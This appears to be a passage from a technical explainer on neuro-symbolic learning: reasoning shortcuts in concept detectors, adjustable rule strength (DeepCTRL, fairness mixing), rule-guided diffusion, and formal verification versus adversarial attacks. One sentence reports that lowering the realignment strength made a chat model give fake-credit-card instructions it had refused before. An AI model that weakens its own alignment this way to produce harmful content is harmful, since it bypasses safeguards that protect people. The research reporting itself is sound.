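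DeepStochLog, a 2022 system that writes rules as a grammar with probabilities, did better than the matrix method on both missing digits. It also barely changed how rotated 6s were read. But its version of the rule turns a rotated 9 directly into a 6 instead of stating "not P, or Q", and this difference may explain part of its success. Neither method transferred well to USPS. The matrix method recognised 42.4% of the 6s and 19.4% of the 9s there, while DeepStochLog recognised 56.6% and 10.7%.

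Two further tasks tested whether the matrix method prevents reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules but assigns the wrong meanings to its intermediate concepts. In one, a network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4 from pairs labelled only with their sums. The training pairs were 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right. The matrix method recognised 41.1% of the digits. Adding 0 + 2 to the training pairs raised this to 68.3%, compared with 97.4% for NeurASP. The matrix method reached 99.5% only after 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 were added as well.

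The other task gave only the remainder of each sum after division by a fixed number. With 25,600 examples and a divisor of 9, the matrix method read 63.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 89.5% for DeepProbLog, a system that computes exact probabilities from logical rules. But the matrix method trained in about two and a half minutes, while DeepProbLog took 52 minutes.

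## A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights

BDD-OIA, a data set from 2020, contains dashcam images with labels for the actions the car should take and for 21 concepts behind those actions, such as red lights and pedestrians. Concept labels are expensive to collect, so most methods that combine a network with rules train on the actions alone. The network estimates which concepts are present, and a fixed rule derives the action from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview that first appeared in October 2025, shows how this can go wrong. Under its simplified rule, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

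The rule treats the two concepts alike, so a network that swaps them still gets every action right. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. A network that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to "red light" stops with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. A network with the two numbers reversed stops with the same probability, so both have the same semantic loss, about 0.09.

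Further training makes the mistake worse. The slope of the stopping probability with respect to one concept's probability is 1 minus the other concept's probability. For the mistaken network, the slope is 0.9 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", so training pushes up the probability of the wrong concept nine times as strongly as that of the right one.

The confusion is harmless as long as the rule stays the same and only the actions matter. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing the concept detector in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency if the road has no pedestrians. The table shows the ambulance's action with a correct detector and three faulty ones. Under the original rule, the car would stop in every case.

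| Image shows | Correct concepts | Concepts swapped | Both read as "red light" | Both read as "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian | stop | **go** | **go** | stop |
| a red light | go | **stop** | go | **stop** |

Two of the faulty detectors make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian. The car's explanations would also be wrong, giving a red light as the reason for stopping when the road ahead has a pedestrian and no light. A formal proof that the car always stops when it detects a "pedestrian" would provide little assurance that it stops for actual pedestrians.

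### Defining and counting shortcuts

This kind of error is called a reasoning shortcut. The network fits the training labels as well as any network could, but the concepts it has learned don't match the true ones. Takemura and Inoue distinguish reasoning shortcuts from vacuous satisfaction, which was the problem with the upside-down 6s.

To count shortcuts, let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if

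β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that pass the first condition, minus one for the correct mapping. In the driving example, "no pedestrian, no red light" is the only combination that lets the car go, so it must map to itself. The other three combinations all mean "stop", and each can map to any of the three. That makes 3³ = 27 mappings, 26 of them shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

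These counts cover only networks that output definite concepts. For methods based on probabilities, such as semantic loss, a mixture of two shortcuts is also a shortcut, so any two shortcuts produce infinitely many more. If the count is zero, each image determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the label, then any network that reaches the lowest possible loss must have the right concepts.

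*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example small enough to list in full. A network learns to read the digits 0 to 3 from only two facts: the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. If the network uses each digit once, eight readings fit both sums.

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
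|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the top row is correct, so there are seven shortcuts. Eight more readings fit if the network may read two different digits as the same one, for example both 0 and 1 as 1, and both 2 and 3 as 2.

Labeling the image of 1 also determines the label for the image of 2, which leaves two of the eight readings. Labeling the image of 0 next leaves only one, whereas labeling the image of 2 would add no information. Two well-chosen labels are therefore enough, but one never is, because it has only four possible values and there are eight readings to distinguish.

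### Why shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues identified four causes in 2023: the rule, the training data, the loss and the range of functions the network can learn.

A rule allows shortcuts when different combinations of concepts lead to the same label. If the label for a dashcam image were a number, with 2 points for a pedestrian and 1 for a red light, each combination would have a different total, so no shortcut would produce the right labels.

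More varied training data can help with some rules. In the digit example, adding the sums 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1 to the training set rules out every wrong reading. But no amount of data helps with the stopping rule, because its 26 shortcuts fit even a training set that contains every combination of concepts.

The loss matters because it normally depends only on the label. The network can also be trained to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which penalises reading two different digits as the same one. In the digit example, this removes the eight shortcuts that use a digit twice but none of the other seven, because a network can still reconstruct the images from swapped digits.

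The number of shortcuts depends on the range of functions the network can learn. In the earlier task of judging whether two images of 0 or 1 show different digits, a network that reads both images together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it has to apply the same digit reader to each image separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

### Checking a rule before training

One way to check for a shortcut is to swap two values in the correct reading. If the training data still fit, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. Suppose three images stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the network learns only that each image is one more than the previous one, where 2 + 1 counts as 0. The readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also fit, but swapping two values can't produce either of them because both change all three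 values.

A complete check has to search all possible readings. Deciding whether only the correct reading fits is coNP-complete. Finding one alternative that fits proves that the answer is no, but every known method for confirming that there is none takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the counting needed to compute semantic loss.

Takemura and colleagues ran a logic solver on eight tasks from rsbench, a 2024 collection of tasks prone to reasoning shortcuts, and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions. No search took much more than half a second on average. They also tried to remove the shortcuts with a greedy procedure that repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one output that the shortcut gets wrong.

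| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use each value once | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colours) | 8 | 10,000+ | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | 10,000+ | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000+ | 10,000+ | 21 |
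| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000+ | 10,000+ | failed |

The figures for the last four tasks are a poor guide to training on the full data, because Takemura and colleagues represented each task by two to eight made-up examples, and more examples can only remove shortcuts. It is also puzzling that the procedure had not finished after 100 rounds on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA. Each round fixes a new output, so 8 rounds for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA should always be enough.

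In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) makes a different objection, that part of the theory assumes all outputs share one list of values and use each value once. This assumption suits digits but not 21 yes-or-no detectors, or objects with separate colours, shapes and materials. Xu shows that the analysis of which shortcuts are mere renamings of one another depends on how one converts such a task to a single list, but does not claim that the counts are wrong. For CLE4EVR, renaming failed to explain 90.91% of the pairs of solutions under the most direct conversion, but explained all of them when each attribute could have its own renaming.

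Xu also compared possible shortcuts with those that training produces. Networks learned several arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits, using ten random seeds per task. In 40,000 test evaluations, they reached the right answer from the wrong digits only 94 times, always when the answer was a product equal to zero. Zero times anything is zero, so that answer gives no information about the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all these errors moved to 7. Confusions were also theoretically possible at 12 other answers, but none occurred. Ordinary misreading would account for about 62 of the 94 cases. Training may therefore find few shortcuts even when many are possible.

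### How good the learned concepts are

Results are much worse on tasks with less informative training data. In experiments from 2023, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts on four data sets, even when the training sets were large and unbiased.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) measured the accuracy of the concepts themselves. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a network sees only some combinations of digits and learns from their sums. In Kand-Logic, it learns shapes and colours from whether they form a pattern. The table covers three ways of training on the rule: DeepProbLog, semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use soft logic. The results in the last two columns also use one labelled image per concept value, either to pretrain the network on altered copies or to build prototypes.

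| Concept accuracy (%) | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| EvenOdd, semantic loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 39 | 92 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, semantic loss | 35 | 91 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 36 | 90 | 91 |

Without concept labels, the networks did about as well as guessing, which would get 10% of the digits and 33% of the shapes and colours right. They also left most of the available concept values unused. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network can classify every pair of digits that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, without learning to recognise digits.

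A prototype is the average of the network's internal representations of a few labelled images. The network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype, so images that look alike tend to get the same concept, even while training with the rule pushes the network to fit the label. This works only if the images of each concept form a cluster and nearly every concept value has labelled examples. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's average F1 over the concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

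Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested older remedies on EvenOdd. One was reconstruction, which makes the network redraw the image from its concepts. Another was an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often. They also tested concept labels, which they provided for every 4 and 9 in the training data.

| Average F1 over the digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
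|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

They conclude that the older remedies match prototypes only when all three (reconstruction, entropy and labels) are combined, and only for two of the methods. In their own figures, though, entropy and labels do equally well without reconstruction. This is probably because the labels fix the meaning of two digits, while the entropy term stops the network from reading the other eight as just one or two values.

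None of these remedies has worked well for driving. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised the F1 of the BDD-OIA concepts from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the gain may be due to chance. The networks did use many more of the available concept values. Dashcam images are hard because each one contains many concepts, and their appearance varies a lot. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tested four kinds of remedy on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

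Large pretrained models don't remove the need for labels either. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested a vision-language model on SDD-OIA. Fine-tuning on concept labels raised the model's concept accuracy from 0% to 37.33% on test images and 31.92% on images that differed from the training data.

### Changing the rule or adding tasks

Another approach is to make the rule more informative, for example by adding that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. This needs no extra labels, but the designer must know what to add, and the training data must include such scenes. It also can't help with tasks such as addition, where the rules are already complete. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*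 proposes a softer version, which uses background knowledge about the concepts to make some combinations more probable without forbidding the rest.

Training on several tasks at once also reduces the number of shortcuts. If the driving network learns both the ordinary rule and the ambulance's emergency rule, with every combination of concepts in the data for each, the number falls from 26 to 3. In all three, the network detects pedestrians correctly and misjudges whether the light is red only when a pedestrian is also present. This approach requires a second set of action labels, in this case from emergency drives.

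The choice of the second task matters. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns from two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. They state that labels for both the sum and the product leave only the correct reading of the digits. That appears to be a mistake, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. A third label for which digit is larger would rule out the swap.

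### Networks that flag doubtful concepts

When shortcuts remain, low confidence can at least show which concepts are unreliable. But ordinary networks trained on rules are often very confident about concepts they have confused. BEARS, a 2024 method, trains several concept detectors on the same task and adds a loss term that pushes them towards different solutions. One detector might read pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Their average then gives both concepts a probability of about 0.5, while the detectors still agree on green lights.

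Five to ten detectors are usually enough, though training them takes correspondingly more computation. The diffusion model described earlier, which reveals its outputs step by step, needs only one network and represents uncertainty about as well or better.

These methods don't correct any concepts, but they show where labels would help most. In the BEARS experiments, having people label the most uncertain concepts reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single network's confidence. If two detectors fit the labels equally well but disagree about a concept, at least one must be wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, though, because they may have learned the same shortcut.

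## Adjusting how strongly a network follows a rule after training

Anyone who trains with a rule penalty has to choose the rule weight λ beforehand, and a bad choice means training again. In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026), a network had to classify handwritten digits and also redraw each one closely enough. With a λ of 10, the redrawing requirement had almost no effect, and with a λ of 1,000, the network classified the digits much less accurately. DeepCTRL, from *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues at Google, 2021), lets the user decide at prediction time how strongly the trained network relies on the rule, by setting a rule strength α from 0 (least) to 1 (most).

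### Two encoders and a random mixture

DeepCTRL has two encoders, which each turn the input into a list of numbers. The network multiplies the data encoder's list by 1 − α and the rule encoder's list by α, joins the two lists end to end, and computes its prediction from the result. The training loss uses the same α:

loss = α × (rule penalty) + ρ × (1 − α) × (loss against the label)

Each batch of training examples gets a new random α. When α is near 0, the prediction depends almost entirely on the data encoder, and the loss depends almost entirely on the error against the labels. As α approaches 1, they depend mostly on the rule encoder and the rule penalty instead. This encourages each encoder to specialise, and varying α trains the network at many of the settings a user might later choose.

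Seo and colleagues draw α from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about 81% of the draws within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution. This is meant to teach the network clearly different behaviour at the two ends first, so that the settings in between blend the two smoothly. Uniform draws gave worse results. On the pendulum task described below, the rule dominated once α passed 0.1.

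The factor ρ is needed because the two losses can differ greatly in size. It equals the rule penalty divided by the label loss, both measured before training starts. If the rule penalty is 20 and the label loss is 0.5, ρ is 40, and at α = 0.5 the two initially count equally. Recalculating ρ after every epoch made little difference.

### Rules without a gradient

The rule "a higher price lowers sales" describes a change, but each training example has only one price and one sales figure. Seo and colleagues therefore run the network twice, first with the actual price and then with the price raised by a random amount of up to 10%. The penalty is

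max( predicted sales at the higher price − predicted sales at the actual price, 0 )

Suppose the network predicts sales of 50 at a price of $4.00 and 53 at $4.20. The penalty is 3, but it would be zero if the second prediction were 47. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty because both predictions depend smoothly on the weights. The extra run adds little time, since most of the training time goes into calculating gradients. An epoch on the retail data took 2.32 seconds, compared with 2.31 for a network without the rule.

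The same method works for rules with a threshold, such as "the risk is higher when blood pressure is above 130". The penalty then applies only if the change moves the input across the threshold.

A network that ignores the price also incurs no penalty, because it predicts the same sales before and after the price rise. As with vacuous satisfaction, a low penalty doesn't show that the network has learned the intended relationship. The penalty covers only small price rises, so it doesn't directly train the network on what happens when a shop doubles a price.

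### A pendulum that must not gain energy

The first experiment used a simulated double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Given the two angles and their rates of change, the network predicted the values of all four a tenth of a second later. Friction drains energy, so the rule was that the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. The simulation supplied 18,000 states for training, 3,000 for validation (choosing settings) and 9,000 for testing.

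Seo and colleagues chose α so that more than 90% of the predictions on the validation data satisfied the rule, which required a value above 0.6. They chose λ for an ordinary rule penalty by the same criterion. The third method in the table adjusts its own rule weight during training, and they chose its other settings to maximize rule satisfaction on the same data.

| Method | Satisfaction rate on test data |
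|---|---|
| DeepCTRL | 80.2% |
| Fixed rule weight | 71.6% |
| Lagrangian method | 50% |

They write that their choice of α "guarantees" the 80.2%, but this figure is the measured share of predictions that satisfied the rule on one set of test data, averaged over ten training runs. About 1,800 of the 9,000 predictions still broke the rule, and the figure does not show which ones. The rate could also differ for a pendulum with another starting position. The same procedure had given over 90% on the validation data, so the rate had already dropped by about ten points on new data from the same simulation. A guarantee for every input would require formal verification or an output layer that cannot break the rule.

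DeepCTRL's advantage over a fixed weight is also less certain than it appears from the table. Seo and colleagues tested only three values of λ, whereas they could vary α finely. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, Seo and Arik (2022) report that raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the satisfaction rate from 0.7 to 0.9. That is hard to reconcile with 71.6% if both figures come from the test data. They add that a still larger λ would bring the rate closer to 1 but make the predictions less accurate. The clearer benefit of DeepCTRL is therefore that trying another α does not require another training run.

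Here too, following the rule more closely usually makes predictions less accurate. On the validation data, the error was lowest at α = 0.2, where only about 60% of the predictions satisfied the rule. Perfect predictions would always satisfy it, but inaccurate ones can too, because the rule only sets an upper limit on the energy. A network could satisfy it by always predicting that the pendulum hangs motionless, and at α = 1 the loss contains no term that would penalise this.

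On the test data, the error was lowest at α = 0.4, where the satisfaction rate was again about 60%. Seo and colleagues therefore suggest that users could choose α for new, unlabeled data by matching the satisfaction rate that worked best on the validation data. They show this only on the pendulum task.

### A rule weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method comes from Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020), who described it in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*. It starts with a rule weight of zero and updates it after every epoch:

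new λ = old λ + step size × total violation on the training data

With a step size of 0.001 and a total violation of 200 in the first epoch, λ rises to 0.2. If the violation falls to 50 in the second epoch, λ rises to 0.25. λ keeps growing as long as the network breaks the rule, and each rule can have its own λ.

The Lagrangian method worked well in Fioretto and colleagues' own experiments, though it did not eliminate rule violations. On a standard model of a power grid, the error in the predicted voltages was 7.15% without rules, 0.12% with all rule weights fixed at 1, and 0.03% with the Lagrangian method. Another network estimated the numerical error of a computation, with the rule that higher precision must not increase the error. After training on 200 examples, it broke the rule 9.6 times on average without a penalty, 35.8 times with a fixed weight, and 7.4 times with the Lagrangian method.

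The 50% satisfaction rate on the pendulum task is surprising because Seo and colleagues had tuned that version to follow the rule. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods. A second version, tuned for accuracy, was less accurate than the other methods and also had a low satisfaction rate. Neither version's tuning carried over from the validation data to the test data, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the method's sensitivity to its settings. I would not conclude much about the Lagrangian method from one task, especially since the developers of a competing method ran the test.

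### When the rule fits only some cases

The price rule is less reliable than the energy rule, because some goods sell better after a price rise. Seo and colleagues tested it on M5, a public data set of retail sales, and grouped the goods by the correlation between price and sales. DeepCTRL predicted weekly sales more accurately than a network without the rule in two groups, goods with correlations below −0.2 and goods with correlations below −0.3. In the group with correlations below −0.1, DeepCTRL's average error was slightly higher than the other network's, at 0.042 compared with 0.041. The best α rose as the correlation became stronger.

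They then applied the network trained on the −0.2 group to other goods. For the −0.1 group, the best α fell from 0.45 to 0.3, and the error was 0.045, compared with 0.050 for a network without the rule. For goods whose sales tended to rise with the price, the best α was 0. The best α can therefore be used to test whether a rule suits the data, but finding it this way required the actual sales figures for the new goods.

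In the third experiment, a network predicted heart disease from data such as age, weight and blood pressure. The rule was that higher systolic blood pressure means a higher risk. Seo and colleagues counted patients as fitting the rule if they had the disease and a pressure of at least 129.5, or no disease and a lower pressure. They trained the network on a group in which most patients did not fit the rule, then applied it to three other groups.

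| Patients | Share who fit the rule | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Training group | 30% | 0 |
| Target 1 | 77% | 1 or higher |
| Target 2 | 50% | between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 40% | about 0.5 |

In the training group, the rule made predictions worse at every strength, and a network without the rule did better than DeepCTRL even at α = 0. In Target 1, the error kept falling as α rose to 1 and then to 1.4, which is outside the range used in training.

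These groups exaggerate the problem that α is meant to solve. In a training group where 70% of patients are exceptions, a network is likely to learn that high blood pressure goes with *good* health. Giving the rule more weight then corrects a mistake caused by how the patients were selected. The experiment shows that α can compensate for a large change in the data, but not how much it would help with an ordinary change, such as using the network at another hospital.

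Choosing α for a single patient is even harder, because whether the patient fits the rule depends on the diagnosis the network is supposed to predict. A clinic could use past diagnoses to estimate the best α for its patients as a whole, but that value would still be wrong for some of them. The user also has to supply the rule, which *ESC-Rules* (2022) names as a drawback of DeepCTRL. *ESC-Rules* takes its own constraints from an ontology, a structured description of the concepts in a field.

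### Adjustable fairness

More recent work applies the idea to fairness, where the appropriate strength may depend on local law or on how serious a wrong prediction would be. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, trained classifiers under the rule that two groups, such as men and women, should receive positive predictions at the same rate. Their method keeps two complete sets of weights, one for accuracy and one for fairness, and runs the network with a mixture:

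weights = (1 − α) × accuracy weights + α × fairness weights

Training draws α uniformly and minimises the label loss plus α times the difference between the groups. Unlike in DeepCTRL, the label loss keeps its full weight at every α, so the network still has to be accurate at α = 1. On income, employment and image data, the single network offered about the same trade-offs as 20 networks each trained with a fixed fairness weight. As α rose, the groups' predictions became more alike and the error rate gradually increased.

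The method uses twice the memory of one fixed network and takes 36% longer to train on average. Han and colleagues state that the method takes 3.53 seconds for 100 levels of fairness on the employment data, compared with 425 seconds for 100 separate networks. They seem to have swapped the two timings, because their detailed results give 3.53 seconds for one fixed network and 4.25 seconds for the adjustable one. The comparison should therefore be 4.25 seconds with 353 seconds, which is still a saving of about 99%.

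*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) argues that existing methods either cannot be adjusted after training or sacrifice more accuracy than necessary for a given level of fairness.

### Turning the teacher up or down

The teacher of Hu and colleagues also has an adjustable strength, although they kept it fixed. The teacher multiplies each of the student's probabilities p by a factor q/p, apart from rescaling. Raising this factor to the power α makes the rule count for less or more:

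new probability ∝ p × (q/p)^α

For the review with the superb acting, the student gave "positive" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.20. Setting α to 0.5 gives 0.38, and setting it to 2 gives 0.04.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same formula for language models in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Here p is a model before training on a reward, such as a score for how much people like a response, and q is the model afterwards. They prove that, for complete responses, changing α is equivalent to repeating the reward training with a different penalty for moving away from the original model. But they apply the formula one word or word fragment at a time, which only approximates applying it to complete responses. Running both models also doubles the time and memory needed.

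One test rewarded summaries whose length fell within a target range. A higher α produced more summaries of the right length, and the results closely matched those of models retrained at each strength. But the summaries also got worse. A model can satisfy a length rule by copying the original text and cutting it off at the right point.

In another test, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as ordinary prose without adding anything. At α = 0.011 it added claims, and at α = 2 it kept to the list and still wrote naturally. At α = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and produced nonsense. Someone could also lower α to get harmful answers. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, the model advised against it at α = 1 but gave instructions at α = 0. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

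### Robots and case-by-case strength

A rule can also steer a diffusion model at each step as it generates a robot's movements, as in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026). A second network predicts the outcome of the planned actions, a formula measures how well that outcome satisfies the rule, and the formula's gradient shifts the actions towards compliance. On a can-moving task, this cut violations from over 80% to 4% without retraining, and the robot still completed the task every time.

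*Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses similar guidance for simulated driving. It generates 64 possible paths at every time step and follows the one that satisfies the rules by the widest margin. In the tests, the car never left its lane, and the method had the lowest collision rate of those compared. These results suggest that applying rules at prediction time can change behaviour a great deal with little loss of performance, at least when the robot has several good ways to do its task.

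Using a single strength for all cases is still crude when a rule fits some cases better than others. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) adapts the strength to each candidate answer. In three simulated environments, including an online shop, language models predicted the outcomes of actions, and a set of rules gave each candidate a second score.

| Average accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Qwen3 (4B) |
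|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no rule scores | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Rule scores at a fixed strength | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Rule scores at an adapted strength | 82.7 | 83.7 |

Adapting the rule strength therefore helped more than adding the rules at a fixed strength. The formula for combining the two scores hardly mattered, since a simple weighted average gave similar results (82.4% and 84.5%).

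## Formal checks of trained networks, and output layers that cannot break a rule

Formal verification and rule-enforcing output layers can guarantee that a network follows a rule on the next input, which the 80.2% satisfaction rate on the pendulum task cannot. In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues used a solver to check trained networks on every input in a small region. For one rule, the solver verified only 31% of the test images, although the networks had survived 99.8% of attacks. In October 2026, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues tested a rule-enforcing layer with formulas written by language models (*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*). The layer always obeyed its formula, but one formula was so wrong that every test prediction broke the intended rule.

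### Training against the worst nearby input

Most of Flinkow and colleagues' rules concern small changes to an image. Robustness, for example, requires the score for the true class to stay the highest, so a network should still classify a handwritten 7 as a 7 after the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the rule covers every point in a 784-dimensional cube centred on the original image.

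The training loss includes the worst violation in the cube:

loss = label loss + λ × (largest rule loss anywhere in the cube)

Nobody can search the whole cube during training, so the method uses an attack called projected gradient descent to look for a point where the rule loss is high. The attack starts near the original image and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the rule loss. If a pixel moves more than 0.2 from its original value, the attack moves it back to that limit. After 20 steps, training adjusts the weights to lower the rule loss at the resulting point.

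The same attack can test the finished network. Any violation it finds proves that the network fails on that image, but the attack can miss violations.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

Suppose only one pixel can change, by an amount d between −0.2 and 0.2, and the true class leads its closest rival by

1 − 30 × max(d − 0.15, 0)

At d = 0 the lead is 1, and small changes in d don't affect it, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow and the network passes. But the lead is negative for any d above about 0.183, and at d = 0.2 it is −0.5. Random testing would probably miss these violations too, since only about 4% of the possible values break the rule.

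A solver can split the problem into two cases. When d is at most 0.15, the lead is always 1. When d is larger, the lead falls in a straight line, so it is lowest at the end of the range, and the solver finds the violation at 0.2. If the lowest value had been positive in both cases, the solver would have proved the rule for all values of d without testing each one.

Image classifiers are usually built from the function max(x, 0), and larger networks contain hundreds or millions of copies of it. Each copy can double the number of cases to check. Flinkow and colleagues used Marabou, a solver that combines this kind of case analysis with linear programming. They gave it 30 seconds per problem and recorded any problem it hadn't solved by then as undecided.

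### Choosing an "and"

Both the attack and the training need the rule written as a loss, which requires a formula for "and". Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) showed in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* that no such formula can have every desirable property. They were designing rewards for robots that learn to follow rules about their movements. If the formula ignores an improvement in one part of the rule, a robot that fixes one of two equally bad faults gets no increase in reward.

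To see the conflict, suppose "and" gives "A and A" the same value as A (idempotence) and allows regrouping (associativity). Then, with soft truth values of 0.4 and 0.5,

(0.4 and 0.4) and 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5

0.4 and (0.5 and 0.5) = 0.4 and 0.5

The two lists on the left have the same value, although the middle statement is truer in the second. An "and" that responds to every part would have to give the second list a higher value, so the three properties can't all hold. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. Flinkow and colleagues consider that awkward for a logic and gave up idempotence instead.

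In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), a statement has a negative loss when it is true and a positive loss when it is false.

| Statement | QLL loss |
|---|---|
| a ≥ b | b − a |
| not A | −A |
| A and B | (1/p) · ln(e^(pA) + e^(pB)) |
| A or B | −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)) |
| if A then B | B − A |

The hardness p is a positive number fixed in advance. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and "or" approaches the smaller. QLL is named after linear logic, a system from the 1980s with two versions of "and". QLL's other version of "and" is plain addition, which the researchers did not use in training.

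Suppose A is true with a loss of −1 and B is false with a loss of 2. With p = 1, the loss of "A and B" is about 2.05. Its slope is 0.95 with respect to B's loss and 0.05 with respect to A's, so training mainly lowers B's loss but still has some effect on A's. With p = 5, the slope for A is less than one millionth.

Giving up idempotence introduces small errors. "A and A" has a loss of A + (ln 2)/p, so with p = 1, two true statements, each with a loss of −0.5, combine to give a loss of 0.19, which counts as false. "Or" errs in the other direction, so two slightly false statements can combine into a true one. These errors affect only training, because Marabou checks the rule in ordinary logic.

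### How much the solver could verify

Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, with the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas (called STL in the table), and with several soft logics. The second rule in the table is for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Even if each pixel changes by up to 0.1, the true class of a garment must score higher than every kind of footwear, and the true class of footwear must score higher than every kind of garment. The rule therefore allows a network to mistake a shirt for a coat but not for a sneaker.

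"Own attack" means the attack used the same logic as the training. The figures are percentages of test images, averaged over five training runs. QLL uses p = 5 for the digits and p = 1 for the clothes.

| Training | Digits: survived own attack | Survived QLL attack | Verified | Clothes: survived own attack | Survived QLL attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 |
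| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 |
| QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 |

In the row for the Łukasiewicz formulas, the networks withstood 92.3% of the attacks on digits that used those same formulas, but almost none of the attacks that used QLL. Random testing is an even weaker check than these attacks. The networks that learned from labels alone satisfied the clothing rule at 99.9% of randomly chosen points near the test images, yet Marabou verified only 19.0% of the images.

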